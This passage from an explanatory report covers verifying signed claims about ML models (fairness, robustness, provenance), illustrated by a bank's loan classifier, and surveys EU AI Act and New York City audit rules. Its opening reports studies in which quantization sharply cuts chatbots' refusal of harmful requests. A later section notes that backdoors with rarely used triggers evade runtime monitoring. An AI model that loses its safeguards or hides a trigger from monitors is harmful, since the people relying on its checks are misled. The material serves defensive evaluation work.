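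**Safety behaviour.** A quantized chatbot can keep its general quality and still lose much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine versions, a standard text-quality score fell by less than 2 points or rose, but the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. Refusal rates in the 8-bit versions changed by at most 2.6 points. Language models did the scoring, though a second judge agreed with the first on about 90% of a large sample, and all nine versions still showed the same pattern under the second judge.

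Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit versions. Under one kind of attack, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of replies after quantization, up from 18.0%. Under another, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of requests, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. The third model showed no significant change under either attack.

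Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the full-precision weights. On average, these had almost no effect, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding, not the size of the errors. A different 4-bit method, Q4_K_M, caused no such shift in Qwen or Llama. Kadadekar also found small changes in refusals with Q4_K_M, at most 2.7 points, but still rejected one of the six versions that used it. Neither the number of bits nor a quality score can therefore replace testing the exact file.

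Kaya's results also show that disagreement bounds can be loose for chatbots. The 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of replies, because a tiny difference in one early word can change the rest of a reply. Yet their overall rates of harmful replies moved by only about 1 point, which was within the margin of error. For the 4-bit Llama, 54 of 400 requests went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way. The disagreement bound is almost 17 points, while the actual shift was 10.3. A provider should report both counts so that the bank can calculate the shift and test whether it is larger than chance would explain.

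Disagreement bounds are least useful after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is usually meant to change the model's answers. Its results also vary from run to run, as Ginjala and colleagues found with speech recognition, so a result for one fine-tuned version cannot be used in place of a result for another.

Fine-tuning can also make the effects of later quantization less predictable. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned models to give less confident answers, quantization changed more of those answers. If a provider fine-tunes the loan classifier and then quantizes it, the auditor should measure the final quantized file, because an earlier fairness result applies to a different model from the one used on applicants.

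## How a verifier decides whether to rely on the record

When the bank decides whether to use the loan classifier, it may have several signed records about it, from different signers and of different ages. It can put each one through the same procedure:

1. Check the signature, and check that the bank accepts this signer for this kind of claim.
2. Match the digest in the record to the model that is making decisions.
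3. Look up the measuring program in a list of accepted programs, and confirm that the auditor drew the audit set after the provider committed to the model.
4. Recalculate the interval from the counts and compare it with the bank's own threshold.
5. Compare the record's age and conditions of use with the live service.
6. Accept the claim, reject it, or ask for a new measurement.

The first check depends on the claim because the bank might trust a credit bureau to describe where a dataset came from but not to measure fairness. The fourth check uses the bank's own threshold because the auditor may have used a more lenient one.

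The bank's next step depends on which check failed. If the signature is invalid or the digest belongs to another model, the bank cannot use the record for this decision. If the interval includes the threshold, the auditor needs more data. If the record has expired, the auditor can repeat the measurement. If the measuring program is unfamiliar, someone has to read its code.

### Two claims about the loan classifier

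The earlier fairness audit of 2,000 applicants was unresolved at the fourth check, so suppose the auditor repeats it with 20,000 new applicants and finds the same approval rates. The bank also has a record from a testing laboratory that used randomized smoothing to certify decisions on 1,000 past applications.

| Check | Fairness claim | Robustness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Auditor accepted for fairness | Laboratory accepted for robustness |
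| Model | Digest matches | Digest matches |
| Program and audit set | Accepted program, fresh data | Accepted program, fresh data |
| Result | Gap of 8 points, interval 6.3 to 9.7; the limit is 10 | 640 correct and certified, or 64%, interval 61% to 67%; the minimum is 60% |
| Age and conditions | Two weeks old; cut-off and precision match the service | Two weeks old; requires a vote over 10,000 noisy copies, but the service runs the model once |
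| Decision | Accept | Reject |

The robustness record is accurate, but it covers the smoothed classifier, and the bank is using the base classifier, which has the same digest. The bank could switch to the smoothed version, but smoothing can change decisions, so the fairness result would no longer apply. All the claims the bank relies on must describe the same configuration.

### Automated gates

A bank that receives many models could have a program make these checks and refuse to load any model without the required records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes such a program for language models. It checks each model, dataset or software package before allowing it to be used in training, fine-tuning or deployment.

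The gate first checks the file format and blocks unsafe ways of loading the file. It then verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use warnings from security tools that monitor the software as it runs. Finally, it returns "allow", "quarantine" or "block" and records the reasons.

In the paper's one worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, and a person decides what to do next. If the model tries to contact an outside server when the organization test-loads it in an isolated environment, the gate can block it.

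Tan and colleagues have designed this gate but have not reported any tests of it. They plan to try it on compromised packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless files, which matter just as much because a gate that quarantined everything would have 100% coverage. They acknowledge that static scans cannot reliably detect subtle backdoors.

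The design also makes little use of measured properties. Its release records include a summary of basic tests and their digests, but the proposal does not give a rule for comparing a fairness interval with a limit, so the bank would have to write one.

### Verification summaries

Checking every record may be too much work for each server that loads the model, and the provider may not want to show every record to every customer. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, in which a trusted party checks the records against a written policy and signs a short statement that the file passed or failed. The bank's risk department could check the loan classifier once, and each server would then need only the summary.

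The server still has to check the summary's signature, the model's digest, the type of statement, who did the checking, the intended use, the result and the level reached. The levels normally describe how securely the software was built. Users can define their own levels, so the bank could create one that means "meets our fairness policy".

The format has some disadvantages for measured properties. The result must be "passed" or "failed", so an unresolved audit has to count as a failure. The time of the check is optional, and there is no expiry field. The bank could add one, but programs that follow SLSA should ignore fields they do not recognize, so another company's software might accept an expired summary.

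Listing the underlying records is also optional, but the bank should insist on it. If the auditor later withdraws the fairness result, the bank will need to know which summaries relied on that result. A summary gives no protection if the signer is dishonest or someone has broken into the signer's systems.

Gates and summaries are already used for ordinary software. SLSA cites Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, as a case study, and Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* documents a tool that issues summaries for software packages. These are evidence that a program can enforce rules about where software came from, but not that it can make good decisions about fairness or robustness. The new track that SLSA (2025) introduced for version 1.2 covers source code management, so SLSA's levels are not expanding toward fairness or robustness either.

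### When a claim stops being valid

An expiry date limits how long the bank can rely on a claim if nobody notices a problem. Some events should end a claim sooner, and each affects different records:

| Event | Claims that end | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a signing key | Everything signed with the key, except records that an independent timestamp places before the theft | Check the evidence again and re-sign, or measure again |
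| Someone finds a mistake in the measuring program or the metric | Every result from that program or metric | Run a corrected program on the same model and data |
| The audit set leaks | Results for models that the provider committed to after the leak | Draw a new audit set |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack | Attack tests and backdoor scans that did not include it | Repeat the test with the new attack |
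| The population changes | Accuracy and fairness results | Draw a new audit set from current applicants |

A robustness certificate stays valid when a stronger attack appears, unless the attack reveals a mistake in the proof or the program. But the share of applications that receive a certificate can change when the population changes.

A signed record keeps its valid signature even after the signer withdraws the claim. The signer therefore has to publish a list of withdrawn records, and the bank has to check it regularly. The list needs a signature and a date too, or someone could keep showing the bank an old copy. If the bank cannot get a recent list, it should treat the claim as expired.

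Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior*, suggest separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the finished model. This would let a certifier withdraw one without withdrawing the others. They tried the scheme on a malware detector that had to resist attempts to disguise malware:

- **Data:** a search found no poisoned examples, so this part passed.
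- **Process:** the rules required both randomized smoothing and training on adversarial examples. The developers had used only smoothing, so this part failed.
- **Model:** the detector caught 96% of disguised malware, above the required 95%, so this part passed.

The certifier can issue certificates for the two parts that passed, or combine all three results under a rule set in advance. The detector passes if the rule counts only its behaviour, but fails if every part must pass. The 96% also needs a confidence interval. If the test used 1,000 disguised samples, the interval would run from about 94.6% to 97%, and the result would be unresolved.

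Anisetti and colleagues leave open how to keep the certificates up to date as the model and its data change.

### Monitoring in use

*Certified Machine-Learning Models* (Damiani and Ardagna, 2020) proposes running statistical tests on a model's behaviour while it is in use and using the results in its certificate. The certifier would not need to know how the provider trained the model.

The bank has to decide carefully when to withdraw the fairness claim, because the measured gap in approval rates varies by chance. Suppose 1,600 men and 400 women apply each month, and the true gap stays at 8 points. The measured gap will be above 10 points in about 24% of months. If the bank withdrew the claim after any such month, it would have about an 80% chance of withdrawing it within six months, even though the true gap had not changed. Combining six months of applications reduces the chance of measuring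 a gap above 10 points to about 4%, but the bank would then take longer to notice a real change.

The overall approval rate is steadier. With 2,000 applications a month, chance alone would almost never push it outside the illustrative record's range of 53% to 63%. The bank could treat a move outside that range as an early warning and order a new fairness audit, while also watching the gap over longer periods.

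Accuracy takes much longer to monitor because borrowers need time to repay or default. If accuracy is far below the attested figure, the population may have changed, or the provider may have known the audit set. Monitoring helps little with backdoors, since whoever planted one may use the trigger only a few times.

### What the EU AI Act requires

If the bank lends in the European Union, the loan classifier will probably fall under the AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use.

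The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provenance record could therefore help a provider show whether and when it changed a model.

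The table lists the main duties relevant to property claims, using the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty | What an attestation could show | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system before release against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand (Article 9) | The result, and that the provider fixed the metric and threshold first | Whether they suit the system's purpose |
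| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias (Article 10) | The make-up of the dataset | Whether it is representative enough, and whether any bias could lead to unlawful discrimination |
| State the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect (Article 13) | That the stated figures came from a particular test | Whether users will see similar results |
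| Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Accuracy, certified accuracy or resistance to named attacks | What level is appropriate |

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the duties it covers. The European Union gave delays in preparing the standards as one reason for the Digital Omnibus, and the standards had still not appeared in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

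Under the Act, certificates from official assessment bodies last at most four years for Annex III uses, and renewal requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. A provider of credit-scoring software assesses its own system, so it would not have such a certificate, but the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* would still require a new assessment after a substantial modification. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the companies using it. This duty is similar to revoking a claim, but it applies to the system rather than to the signed record.

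### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, so it would not apply to the loan classifier. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules require the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit because of a low ratio.

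The rules do not require a confidence interval. If a hiring tool selected 60% of 1,600 men and 52% of 400 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.87, with a 95% interval from about 0.78 to 0.96. The published ratio would look comfortably above the four-fifths level in the US hiring guideline, but the interval includes ratios below that level.

### Does the law recognize attestations?

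Local Law 144 does not recognize a cryptographic or hardware attestation as proof of a bias audit, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and their providers do not name one as evidence. The closest thing in the Digital Omnibus is a manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This legal declaration can count towards the cybersecurity duties in Article 15 of the AI Act, but it need not include a cryptographic proof.

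A provider may still put attestations in its technical documentation as supporting evidence. A zero-knowledge proof would help the provider less with a regulator than with a customer, because regulators can demand all the information needed to show that a system complies, and must keep it confidential. A future harmonised standard could give attestations more legal weight by accepting them as a way to document tests.

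Privacy rules may also limit some audits. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers and users of AI systems generally may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. An auditor might therefore be unable to send the provider a file containing ethnicity, or keep the file to repeat the measurement later.

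### Easier compliance or false precision?

Attestations could make some compliance work easier. A timestamped commitment to the metric and threshold is good evidence that the provider chose them before testing. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, and digests would show whether anyone had altered it. Some compliance work is already partly automated. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* matches engineering practices, such as packaging software to always run in the same environment, to parts of Article 15.

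A signed number can make a contested judgement look settled. The appliedAI Institute itself notes that the EU AI Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions. The loan classifier's 8-point gap passes a 10-point limit but would fail a 5-point one, and no measurement can determine which limit is right. A provider that signs only "fairness: passed" hides which limit it used.

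Checklists, which need no cryptography, can also record that a test was done without recording its result. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no questions for demonstrating compliance, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer "yes" even if its system did badly on them. Signing the answer would make it harder to deny later, but would not add the test results.

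The objection applies much more strongly to signed verdicts than to signed measurements. If the record contains the counts, the interval and the threshold, a regulator or a rejected applicant can apply a different threshold to the same evidence. The bank should also require a separate signed statement of who chose the metric and threshold, and why, so that anyone can challenge that choice without disputing the measurement.
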